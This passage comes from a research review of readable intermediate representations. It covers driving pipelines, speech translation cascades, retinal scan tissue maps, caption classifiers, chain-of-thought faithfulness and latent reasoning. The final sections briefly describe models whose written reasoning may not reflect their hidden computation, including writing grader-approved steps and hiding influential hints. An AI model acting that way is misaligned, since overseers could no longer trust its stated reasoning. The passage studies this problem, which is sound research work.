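The performance and computing penalties of these designs cannot be ranked because the models, training data and baselines differ. Kerce and Fox used school materials, Gao and colleagues used Python code, and the others used web text. The units also differ. The Prototype Transformer's 14% increase in perplexity is only a 4% increase in loss, while the Parity and weight-sparse figures measure the extra computation needed to reach a similar loss.

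| Method | Largest size tested | Reported cost | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 170 million weights | 46 million extra weights for the same perplexity, 5.6 points lower on grammar | words that each sense promotes |
| Dual-Stream, Kronecker mixing | 23 or 29 million weights | 2.5% higher loss, plus about 3.5% for the two streams | which part made a change, and how strongly heads are linked |
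| Prototype Transformer | 12 layers, stream of 512 numbers | 14% higher perplexity, 4 points lower on GLUE | approximate themes of channels, named after training |
| Parity Transformer | 1.3 billion weights | about 8 times the training cost for a similar loss | active features, named after training |
| Weight-sparse transformer | tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for similar ability | complete circuits for simple tasks |

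## Pipelines in driving, speech translation and medical imaging

Engineers have built readable pipelines for practical use in driving, speech translation and medical imaging, whereas the redesigned transformers are small research models. These pipelines compete with end-to-end networks. The modules in a driving pipeline pass along boxes drawn around road users and the paths those users are likely to take. In speech translation they pass along a transcript, and in one well-known system for eye scans they pass along a map of the tissues in the retina.

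### What a driving pipeline passes on

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for self-driving cars. A perception module uses cameras and other sensors to find vehicles, pedestrians and the drivable area. A prediction module forecasts where the vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A planning module then chooses a path for the car, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can debug, improve or replace each module separately.

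The planner receives only the information in the boxes and paths. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically outputs a box and a class label and leaves out the surrounding scene. A child running after a ball and an adult waiting for a bus might both reach the planner as a box labelled "pedestrian", although a human driver would treat them very differently.

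The modules may also have different goals. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that developers may train perception modules for detection scores that have little to do with planning. A detector could raise its score as much by finding a parked car behind a fence as by finding the cyclist directly ahead.

### UniAD: the same stages, trained together

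Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, kept the stages but trained them as one network, called UniAD. It combines the images from several cameras into a grid that represents the scene from above, with a list of features for each cell. Five modules then work from this grid:

1. The tracking module finds road users and follows them from one moment to the next.
2. The mapping module marks lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
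3. The motion module predicts several possible paths for each road user.
4. The occupancy module predicts which cells will be occupied at each future moment, and by whom.
5. The planner chooses the car's own path.

The tracking and mapping modules train first, for six passes through the data, and then the whole network trains together for 20 more. Hu and colleagues found this more stable. Glasmachers' grid robot also learned best in stages.

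UniAD's modules mostly pass each other queries instead of boxes. Each query is a list of unnamed numbers that represents one road user or piece of road. The network also decodes the queries into boxes, lanes and paths, and training compares these with human labels. So a person can read what the tracking module found, but the motion module receives the queries, which can hold much more information. One reason for this choice, according to the paper's supplement, is that developers usually train separate forecasting modules on boxes that people have drawn, but a car on the road has only a detector's imperfect boxes.

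One readable state does affect the plan directly. After the planner has proposed a path $\hat\tau$, a fixed formula adjusts it using the occupancy map. The adjusted path $\tau$ minimises

$$f(\tau)=\lambda_1\lVert\tau-\hat\tau\rVert^2+\lambda_2\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O_t)$$

The first term keeps the path close to the planner's proposal. In the second, $\hat O_t$ is the set of cells the model predicts will be occupied at time $t$, and $D$ is large if the car would be near one of them. Training can't change how the formula uses the map.

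Hu and colleagues tested UniAD on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They compared the path UniAD planned with the one the human driver took, and checked whether a car following UniAD's path would have hit anything in the recording.

| Modules in the network | Average distance from the driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Planner, tracking, mapping, motion | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
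| All five | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| All five tasks, as separate outputs | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

The last row shows a network that predicts everything from shared features, without passing information between tasks. It did worse than the planner alone. Unlike in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, the extra labels helped only when the planner could use the other tasks' predictions.

Most of the drop in collisions came with the occupancy module. In a separate test of the planner's design, adding the fixed formula lowered the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53% but raised the average distance from the human's path from 1.07 to 1.15 metres. Much of UniAD's safety gain may therefore come from its most traditional component, a readable map that feeds a hand-written rule.

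Adding the planner did little to improve the other modules. The tracking score stayed about the same, and the average error of the predicted paths rose slightly, from 0.710 to 0.728 metres. Hu and colleagues accept that specialised systems beat UniAD at some perception tasks, because they want perception to support planning.

They also describe cases where the tracking module missed an object or got its direction badly wrong, yet the planned path was still reasonable. They count this as a strength, and it is one for the passengers. But it would mislead a person who uses the module's boxes to check the plan, since the planner can react to something that no box shows. Presumably it can also ignore something that a box shows.

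The labelled stages may not be necessary either. UniAD needs expensive three-dimensional labels, but *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents a planner that does not. The planner's collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast.

### Recorded drives and simulated ones

All of these UniAD results come from open-loop tests, in which the model plans a path from recorded driving but its plan doesn't affect the recording. If the model steers slightly too far left, the next image still shows the view from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a car, usually in a simulator, so its mistakes change the images it receives next. Small errors can then build up until the car is in a situation that the model's training data hardly covered.

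A planner can score well in open-loop tests while making little use of its cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) found that planners tested on nuScenes tend to rely mostly on the car's own speed and similar readings when they have them, because many of the recorded situations are simple. For example, a car that has been driving straight at a steady speed will usually continue to do so.

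*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in a closed-loop test. On Bench2Drive, a later benchmark in the CARLA simulator, UniAD successfully completed only 16.4% of the 220 short routes. This figure appears in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (March 2026), in which Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics asked which parts of such systems help when the car has to drive.

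Their own network also builds a 100-by-100 grid of features seen from above. They limited how much of it the planner receives, first by hiding the cells furthest to the left and right, then by merging each square patch of cells into one cell.

| Cells the planner receives | Routes completed | Open-loop path error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
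| 25 × 15 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Reducing 10,000 cells to 375 raised the success rate by 21 points. The open-loop error hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on recordings would have missed the improvement. A further cut to 240 cells removed most of the gain, which suggests that the planner had begun to lose information it needed.

Holtz and colleagues think a planner with access to every cell learns shortcuts, such as associating a distant building with a turn. Maps of the planner's attention showed sharp peaks in distant or irrelevant places and, in one case, almost no attention to oncoming traffic. Attention maps are weak evidence, but another result supports the explanation. Hiding the outer cells during testing, without retraining the planner, raised the success rate from 36.4% to 41.4%, which suggests that the information in those cells was making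 the planner worse.

The same restriction helped much less on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings in which the other traffic doesn't react to the car. Merging cells raised the score from 85.6 to 86.6, and hiding cells added 0.7. The large effect may partly depend on the simulator or how it penalizes errors. Holtz and colleagues also warn that the method might not suit motorways, where a car has to see far ahead.

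The 375 merged cells hold unnamed features that nobody can read, so the result is evidence for narrow interfaces, but not for readable ones. A planner that received only a list of boxes, which is also narrow, might avoid the same shortcuts, but this experiment doesn't test that. In early tests, Holtz and colleagues also found no clear closed-loop benefit from training the network to predict several of UniAD's other readable outputs, so they kept only object detection.

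With more training data and a different kind of planner, their final model, BevAD, completed 72.7% of the routes. UniAD completed 16.4%, but the two models learned from different demonstration drives and use different image networks, so the gap doesn't measure how much UniAD's stages reduce its performance. UniAD's planner may also be unusually weak. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a new training objective lowered UniAD's driving score from 45.1 to 40.5 with the original planner, but raised it to 59.4 with a new planner and the rest of the model kept the same. The paper attributes this to the original planner compressing the whole scene into a single query, which would be another case of an interface that is too narrow.

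Joint designs have also beaten sequential ones in closed-loop driving. *HiP-AD* (2025) compared two versions of one network. The version that ran perception and planning side by side, exchanging information repeatedly, did significantly better on a small set of Bench2Drive routes than the version that finished perception first. *UniTeD* (2026) reports better planning scores from a unified design than from separate perception and planning. These experiments show that planning improves when it can influence perception, but not how well a pipeline that passed only boxes and paths would do with the same data and an equally modern planner.

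### What the companies use

The term "end-to-end" has become less informative as companies have adopted it. Guan and colleagues apply it to any system whose parts are trained to improve the final driving behaviour, including systems with maps, objects and other structured states. They think the important question is whether those states support safe planning, not whether a system has them.

Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software describe a single end-to-end network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider this version, released in 2024, a turning point for the industry. Wayve, a London company, has built its driving software around end-to-end learning from the beginning.

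In a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo describes a model whose parts exchange learned hidden states and can train together. The model also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo uses for simulation and for checking its driving. This design resembles UniAD more than a classical pipeline or a single opaque network.

Nebot and Berrio Perez write that end-to-end systems had begun to outperform modular ones by 2024–2025. Commercial services are poor evidence for this because they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of dividing a system into modules. In Austin, for example, Waymo used cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla used only cameras and started with a safety driver in the passenger seat.

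### A transcript between hearing and translating

A cascaded speech translator consists of a recogniser, which transcribes the speech, and a translator, which receives only the transcript. A direct system produces translated text from speech without first producing a transcript. Anyone who speaks the original language can check a cascade's transcript for recognition errors and correct them.

A transcript is also less likely than most of the intermediate states described so far to carry information beyond its plain meaning. Developers usually train the recogniser and the translator separately, on text that people wrote, so the recogniser isn't rewarded for hiding extra information in odd spellings. The translator has no access to the audio except through the transcript. In Koh and colleagues' terms, this is sequential or independent training, and the transcript's vocabulary is rich enough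 to express most of what a translation needs.

The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) compares systems every year, and 32 teams took part in 2025 (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*, 2025). *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that cascades outperformed direct systems in the 2024 and 2025 campaigns for several language pairs and recording conditions, especially cascades that combine a strong speech model with a large language model. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that cascades also did better in 2025 at simultaneous translation, where the system translates while the speaker is still talking.

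These rankings partly reflect what teams chose to enter. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) notes that every system in the 2024 offline task, which allows translation after the recording has finished, was a cascade. This shows which approach expert teams trusted, but not how well a direct system would have done with the same effort. The paper's own direct models beat SeamlessM4T, an established direct model, at English-to-German translation, but trailed a cascade of two existing models.

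*How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) offers a closer comparison, using three speech models that can either transcribe or translate. It tested each model both as a direct translator and as the first step of a cascade, in which the model transcribed the speech and a separate model, MADLAD, translated the transcript. The cascades generally did better, and only one direct system, based on Whisper, was competitive.

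Using the same speech model in both systems removes one source of unfairness, but the cascade also has a second model trained on a lot of text. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of adding a specialist translator. A transcript makes it easy to add one, since any translator that accepts text will fit, but the experiment doesn't measure whether using a transcript itself helps or hurts.

Much of the cascades' advantage comes from having more training data. A recogniser learns from transcribed speech and a translator from texts paired with their translations, and people produce large amounts of both for other purposes. A direct system needs recordings paired with translations. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task* (2025) notes that these are scarce and costly.

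If that is the main reason, the gap should shrink when direct systems get suitable data or start from large pretrained models, and there are signs that it does. *TeluguST-46* (2025) compared direct models with cascades on Telugu speech with English translations. The direct models initially did worse, but after further training on Telugu, the best versions of SeamlessM4T came close to the cascades.

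*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compared two cascades that produce spoken output with two systems that don't divide the task into stages. One of the undivided systems, Qwen3-Omni, a large language model that accepts and produces speech, gave the best text quality for translation into English on one standard dataset. The paper attributes the cascades' lower scores to errors that spread from one stage to the next. The result shows that cascades no longer always perform better, but it can't settle which design is better because the benchmark covered only four systems, which differed in size and training data.

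Direct systems can also be small. *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation as CUNI Submission* (Sharipov Ortega and Macháček, 2026) describes a model with a billion weights, entered at IWSLT 2026, that translates from 25 languages into 25. The model beat baselines of similar size in tests that ignored computing time. A cascade has to fit two models into the same memory, which is limited on a phone.

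### What a transcript leaves out

If someone says "you're leaving tomorrow" with a rising voice, the recogniser may omit the question mark, and the translator will then turn the question into a statement. The stress in "I didn't say *he* took it" implies that somebody else did, but an ordinary transcript doesn't mark stress. It also drops pauses, hesitation, sarcasm and the speed of speech. These matter more when the output is also speech, because a listener expects the translated voice to sound worried or amused where the speaker did.

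The undivided systems in the speech-to-speech benchmark produced clearly more natural-sounding speech than the cascades. When translating from English, Qwen3-Omni scored 4.32 out of 5 on an automatic measure of naturalness and the other undivided system scored 3.65, with both cascades well behind. The measure doesn't assess whether a translation keeps the speaker's tone, so a system could score well with a pleasant, fluent voice that expresses nothing of the speaker's mood.

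*The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder property, whether a translation preserves the speaker's intent, such as to reassure or object. The best system scored 1.2 points below people on a five-point scale. Evidently, a system must not only recognize the speaker's tone but also learn to express it in another language, which training on most data doesn't reward.

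Developers could instead add the missing information to the interface. A recogniser might add a time to every word, mark stressed words and label questions. Like the striped tail in the bird example, this improves the best performance the system can reach, but someone has to decide which features of speech to label, and the translator has to learn from text that contains those labels.

### A map of the retina

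The medical example uses optical coherence tomography, which produces a three-dimensional image of the layers at the back of the eye. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-network system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London developed together. The first network labels every point of the scan with one of 15 classes, including normal tissues, signs of disease such as fluid, and faults in the image. The second network receives only this tissue map. It estimates which diseases are present and recommends one of four levels of urgency, from immediate referral to observation.

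A doctor can lay the map over the scan and look for fluid that the first network missed. Some regions are ambiguous even to experts, so the system maps each scan with five versions of the first network. Where the maps differ, the doctor can see that the evidence is unclear.

Because the map separates the two networks, they could be trained on different data. The first was trained on 877 scans in which people had marked tissues by hand in selected slices. The second was trained using 14,884 scans with diagnoses and referral decisions. Marking tissues in all of those would have taken an enormous amount of work, and 877 scans would probably have been too few to learn diagnosis from.

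The system's referral recommendation was wrong for 5.5% of 997 new patients. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The best two specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of patients, and the other six experts did worse. De Fauw and colleagues describe the system as comparable to the best specialists, which is fair, since a difference of about a dozen patients could easily be chance. The experts also improved when they had the information normally available in a clinic, including a photograph of the retina and notes about the patient.

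The most relevant test for a readable interface used a different make of scanner, whose images look different. The unchanged system got 46.6% of referrals wrong. The researchers then marked tissues in 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the first network but not the second. The error rate fell to 3.4% on 116 patients.

Four mistakes in 116 patients are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the system may not be any better on the new scanner than on the old one. But the drop from 46.6% is far too large to be chance. It also suggests that the second network uses the features in the map for their medical meaning, such as fluid under the retina, which is a sign of disease whichever scanner recorded it. If the second network had learned to rely on odd details in the first one's output, as Koh and colleagues' jointly trained label predictor apparently did,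 retraining the first network would probably have made the second one fail.

An end-to-end network would have needed scans from the new machine with diagnoses attached, perhaps thousands, though nobody can know how many without trying.

In *Predicting conversion to wet age-related macular degeneration using deep learning*, Yim, Chopra and colleagues (2020), who included much of the same team, combined a model that receives the tissue map with one that receives the raw scan. The system was designed to predict whether a patient with the disease in one eye would develop it in the other within six months. At a setting that found 80% of the scans that preceded the disease, it also raised a false alarm on 45% of the rest. It still did better than five of six experts.

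For diagnosis, doctors already know which tissues matter, and the first network's 15 classes cover most of them. Nobody has a complete list of the early signs that a healthy-looking eye will get worse, so it makes sense to let a model search the raw scan as well. But the raw scan is then a side channel, and a new scanner could disrupt the model that uses it, as one disrupted the original system.

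### Separate data or joint data

The best design in each field depends heavily on which training examples are easy to get. Every trip in a car with a human driver produces examples of the whole task, because the car records camera images together with the correct steering. Labels for boxes and lanes take extra work. In speech translation, examples of the separate steps, such as transcripts and translated texts, have been common, while translated recordings have been rare. For eye scans, a hospital's records supply diagnoses, but a small number of carefully marked scans made those records usable with more than one scanner.

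Performance also depends on how much of the information needed for a task the readable state can express. Text preserves nearly everything a written translation needs but much less of what a spoken one needs, and spoken translation is roughly where the undivided systems have their clearest lead. The tissue map was sufficient for referral but apparently not for prediction. Boxes and single predicted paths leave out much of what a driver notices, and the driving systems mostly dealt with this by passing unnamed features alongside them.

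Developers who make that choice lose the ability to replace parts independently. Someone who builds a better speech recogniser can connect it to an existing translator immediately, because both use ordinary text. A better tracking module for UniAD would have to produce queries that the motion module can use. Because those queries got their meaning from joint training, the developers would have to train the later modules again.

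## Sentences as the intermediate state

In a cascaded speech translator, the words passed between modules come from the speaker. In other systems, a model writes the words to describe a picture or work through a problem. Sentences have an advantage over a list of concepts because nobody has to decide beforehand what they can describe.

### Classifying a picture from its description

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, built an image classifier whose last module receives only text:

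1. A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, writes several descriptions of the picture. Its prompt asks for details such as colour, shape and texture, and discourages it from naming the object.
2. Software replaces any class name that slips through with a phrase such as "the object".
3. A text classifier scores every class for each description, and the system averages the scores.

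The multimodal model's weights never change, so training can't teach it to hide the answer in its wording.

The table compares this design with PS-CBM and HybridCBM, two recent concept models that get their values from image networks.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption bottleneck | 81.1% | 76.9% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| PS-CBM | 72.1% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 97.9% | 74.0% |
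| HybridCBM | 86.2% | 84.3% | 92.6% | 99.2% | 83.7% |

The three models use different base networks and none is an unrestricted image classifier, so the table doesn't show how much the captions reduce accuracy. The result on flowers stands out, at 14 to 15 points below the other two. English may have too few ordinary words for the differences between petals, or the small captioning model may describe flowers badly.

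In Cagliyan and colleagues' design, the classifier sees only the captions and can't change how they're written. The researchers call the design leakage-free by construction, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a frozen concept predictor can leak. For example, a captioning model that recognises a species might mention its usual wing colour when a branch hides the wing. Deleting the species' name from the caption wouldn't prevent this. Blurring the wing, as Saralajew and colleagues did, would show how often it happens.

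Cagliyan and colleagues tested whether editing the text changes the answer. In each of three datasets, they took the 20 classes with the most errors and added one phrase typical of the true class to every caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds.

A person correcting captions would probably gain less. The researchers used the correct class to choose which phrase to add, whether or not the photograph showed that feature. They had also ranked phrases by how much deleting each one lowered the score for the class, so adding the top one was likely to raise it. The test does show that the classifier responds to single phrases in the expected direction.

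### When a model writes its own working

A language model can write out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it answers. In one question from GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A model might write "10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70" and then answer 70. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the 30 and the 40 are available when it adds.

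This text is only a partial bottleneck. The caption classifier receives only the captions, but a language model still has the question and can use the hidden states from every earlier position through attention. Those states may contain the answer before the model writes any of its working.

However, hidden states in an ordinary transformer only feed into higher layers, and only the token the model has just written returns to the first layer. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can handle, the model has to write intermediate results in the text. A shorter calculation can take place entirely in the hidden states, with the text as commentary. The text is therefore more likely to be the model's actual reasoning when a problem needs many consecutive steps than when the model could have answered immediately.

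*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) considers three explanations for why written steps help: the content of the text, the hidden states behind it, and the extra computation. There is some evidence for each. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit, which supports the extra-computation explanation. In other studies, hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing the relevant steps. Models also often fail to mention a hint that influenced their answer.

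Wang concludes that researchers should treat the hidden states as the reasoning by default and the text as a partial interface to it. The exception is a system that forces the answer to depend on the text, for example by having a separate solver or tool compute the answer from it. Wang accepts that this ranking is provisional, because few of the studies held the amount of computation fixed.

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, tested the text's influence more directly. They changed one number in a question to make a twin question with a different answer, then inserted the model's working for the twin into the original question. If Carmen solves 4 crosswords in the twin, a model that follows the inserted working should answer 80 instead of 70. When the working was written text, the model gave the twin's answer in 97% of pairs.

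That is strong evidence that this model used its text. But the model was small, with about a billion weights, and was trained to write bare equations. A much larger model that can do such sums without writing anything might ignore the inserted text and answer 70.

### How much a word can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$ bits. A vector of 4,096 values carries 4,096 bits even if only one bit of each value is reliable, as much as about 250 tokens. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give the general limits:

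$$\text{text}\le N\log_2|V|,\qquad \text{vectors}\le T\,g\,d\,B$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $|V|$ the vocabulary size. $T$ is the number of steps, $g$ the number of vectors per step, $d$ the number of values per vector and $B$ the number of reliable bits per value. Real text carries much less information than its limit because grammar and meaning make most words partly predictable. A vector may also carry far less than its limit, and Chen and colleagues note that some of what it carries may be noise or spurious patterns.

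More capacity doesn't necessarily help. Ouali and colleagues compressed written steps into 8 vectors of 512 values each and trained a model to generate such vectors from the question. With 32 vectors instead of 8, a decoder could recover 99.4% of the written chains exactly, up from 96.8%. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 25.4%, because the model had to generate every extra detail that the larger code stored. Carmen's working takes about 20 tokens, so it can carry at most around 330 bits. For problems like hers, text is unlikely to be limited by its bandwidth.

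### Passing vectors in place of words

Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps as vectors, and the model writes only the answer. The main attraction is speed, since a few vectors can replace a long text. Researchers have tried several ways to produce them:

- Coconut feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input, instead of turning it into a word. Training replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time.
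- CODI also feeds vectors back. It trains one model both to write its steps and to work without them, and pulls the hidden states of the two modes together just before the answer.
- LOTUS, from Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, adds 150 blank positions after the question and runs the whole network over them repeatedly. Training matches each position to one token of the written steps.
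- FLaRe, Ouali and colleagues' method, starts with random noise and refines it into the 8 vectors described above.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for models that started from the same base network within each row.

| Comparison | No steps | Written steps | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS, 3 billion weights, steps as equations | 38.3% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| LOTUS, 3 billion weights, steps as sentences | | 68.4% | 68.1% |
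| FLaRe, 1 billion weights | 35.0% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| FLaRe, 3 billion weights | 39.2% | 72.4% | 65.2% |

LOTUS comes closest to written steps. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast as writing the steps as equations and 6.9 times as fast as writing them in full sentences. The speedup over equations was 2.1 times when the time to read the question and write the answer was included. In Fan and colleagues' own comparison, CODI reached only 60.8% at this size, so the good result depends on the method.

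Ouali and colleagues report that, with the smaller model, a quick version of FLaRe reached 97% of the accuracy of written steps at about a quarter of the delay. In the table, FLaRe reaches about 95% of the written-step accuracy with a billion weights and 90% with three billion. FLaRe also trained on extra solutions and questions, so the comparison is not fully matched.

These models solve school arithmetic with chains of around 30 tokens when the steps are equations. Longer chains could allow larger token savings. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that replaced about 2,840 tokens of reasoning per case with 10 vectors, which cut its output to 122 tokens. One quality score fell from 0.351 to 0.346, and another rose from 0.064 to 0.065.

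Some systems combine vectors with text. *LaTER* (2026) has a 14-billion-weight model explore a problem in vectors first and then check its ideas in writing. Without extra training, this raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 70.0% to 73.3% and used about a third fewer tokens. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to one more correct answer, and the reduction in tokens is the more convincing result. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that combining written steps with a second pass through the network gave a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. A developer may therefore be able to keep readable text for the part of the reasoning that most needs checking.

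### Whether the vectors do any work

A model that accepts vectors might not need them. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) interrupted the reasoning of Coconut and CODI models and forced them to answer immediately. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps to reach a stable answer.

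The latent models had still beaten the models that answered directly, but only the latent models had trained on worked solutions. To remove this advantage, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, reason in writing or reason with vectors. On the logic puzzles, these models' direct answers scored within 0.4 points of their answers with vectors. The puzzles had been used to showcase the idea that vectors let a model explore many paths at once, but these results don't support that idea for these models.

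On arithmetic, cutting the vectors short did change the answers. But in the models with all three modes, written steps beat vectors by 3.5 to 29.3 points, and vectors beat direct answers by at most 5.9 points. Learning three modes at once may have weakened the latent one, so these gaps are not a fair estimate of those for the best methods. They show that a latent model's accuracy can come more from its training material than from its vectors.

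Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one vector at a time to zero. In several models this changed 10–20% or more of answers on GSM8K, but mostly under 10% of answers to common-sense questions. They also found that changing a written step mainly affected the next step, whereas changing a vector often directly affected much later ones, sometimes the last. Decoded vectors may therefore look like a sequence of steps even when each one does not build mainly on the one before it.

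The twin test supports the same conclusion. When Ouali and colleagues inserted the twin's vectors, the answer followed them in 7% of pairs for Coconut, 32% for CODI and 37–40% for FLaRe, compared with 97% for written steps. Part of the shortfall comes from vectors that were already wrong. On pairs where the model had answered both questions correctly, FLaRe's rate was 91% after its first stage of training. The second stage made FLaRe more accurate, but the rate fell to 76%.

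### Turning the vectors back into words

Researchers can often recover steps from the vectors by finding the words they most resemble. For Carmen's problem, the closest matches in a Coconut model include 30, then 40, then 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete correct solutions among the ten closest words at each vector, and allowed numbers from the question to fill the gaps. They found one for 65–93% of the problems answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 24–36% of those answered wrongly. As a control, they looked for solutions to five other problems, and found one of them in only 2–8% of cases.

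These figures show that the vectors contain the steps, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that this is a correlation and doesn't prove that the model uses them. They then changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. They did this on a subset of problems with suitable numbers. For the smallest Coconut model, they could confirm a full chain for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three.

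The recovered steps may be readable because of how the models were trained. All of these models learned from written solutions, and LOTUS was trained specifically to make each position resemble a particular word. On test questions, the correct word was the closest match at 71% of its positions. A model that developed its own vectors without such training might be much harder to decode.

Longer chains are also harder to decode. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained small CODI models on a task in which each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. They could decode the intermediate results when the task had two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two results when it had four or more.

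Skipping steps can be sensible here because some steps erase information from earlier ones. For example, if the next input is 25, only whether the current number is odd or even matters. When the divisor was a prime number instead, no non-zero input erased anything, so the task depended more on every step. But accuracy fell, and the intermediate results largely disappeared from the vectors.

A decoder can also make a model's reasoning look better than it is. In FLaRe, a separate network turns the model's vectors into written steps. The answers in this text were right 62.6% of the time, while the model's own answers from the same vectors were right 59.1% of the time. A reader would sometimes find a correct solution beside a wrong answer. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can correct small errors in a vector, so the text is a useful clue but a poor record of what the model did with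 the vector.

### Rewarding the steps or the answer

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued that developers should build AI systems from steps that people understand, and train them by judging those steps directly. For questions such as which long-term policy will work, the outcome may arrive too late to learn from. If developers train a system on a measurable substitute for that outcome, it may learn to raise the measure without doing what people wanted.

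In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that, on school mathematics problems, feedback on final answers produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, with less labelling. But to get correct reasoning as well, they needed feedback on steps or a learned scorer that imitated it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used learned scorers to choose among many solutions to competition mathematics problems. The chosen solution was correct for 78% of problems when the scorer was trained on steps, compared with 72% when it was trained on final answers.

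Both results fit the theory that step labels can make learning easier, but they don't show that the approved steps produced the answer. A grader can only reward the written steps, so a model that can solve a problem in its hidden states could learn to write whatever steps the grader approves. This risk is smaller when the problem is too long to solve without the text.

The same comparison now appears in research on latent reasoning, where the steps supervise vectors instead of text. In LOTUS, adding step labels to training on answers raised accuracy from 63.3% to 70.0%. Chen and colleagues found a larger effect in GPT-2, a much smaller model:

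| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Direct answers, no steps | 18.7% |
| Vectors, trained on answers only | 18.3% at best |
| Vectors, written steps replaced gradually | 31.2% |
| The same, plus matching an average of each step's word vectors | 23.2% |
| The same, plus a decoder that must recover each step | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

When the model was trained only on answers, most of the training signal reached only the first vector, and the later ones learned little. The fourth row shows that the form of supervision also matters. Training the model to match an average of word vectors made it worse, because the average loses much of a step's content, such as word order. A decoder requires only that the step be recoverable, so the model can store it in any form that allows this.

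That freedom also makes the reasoning harder to check. The decoder's training ensures that each vector contains its reasoning step, but the answer can depend on anything else in the vector.
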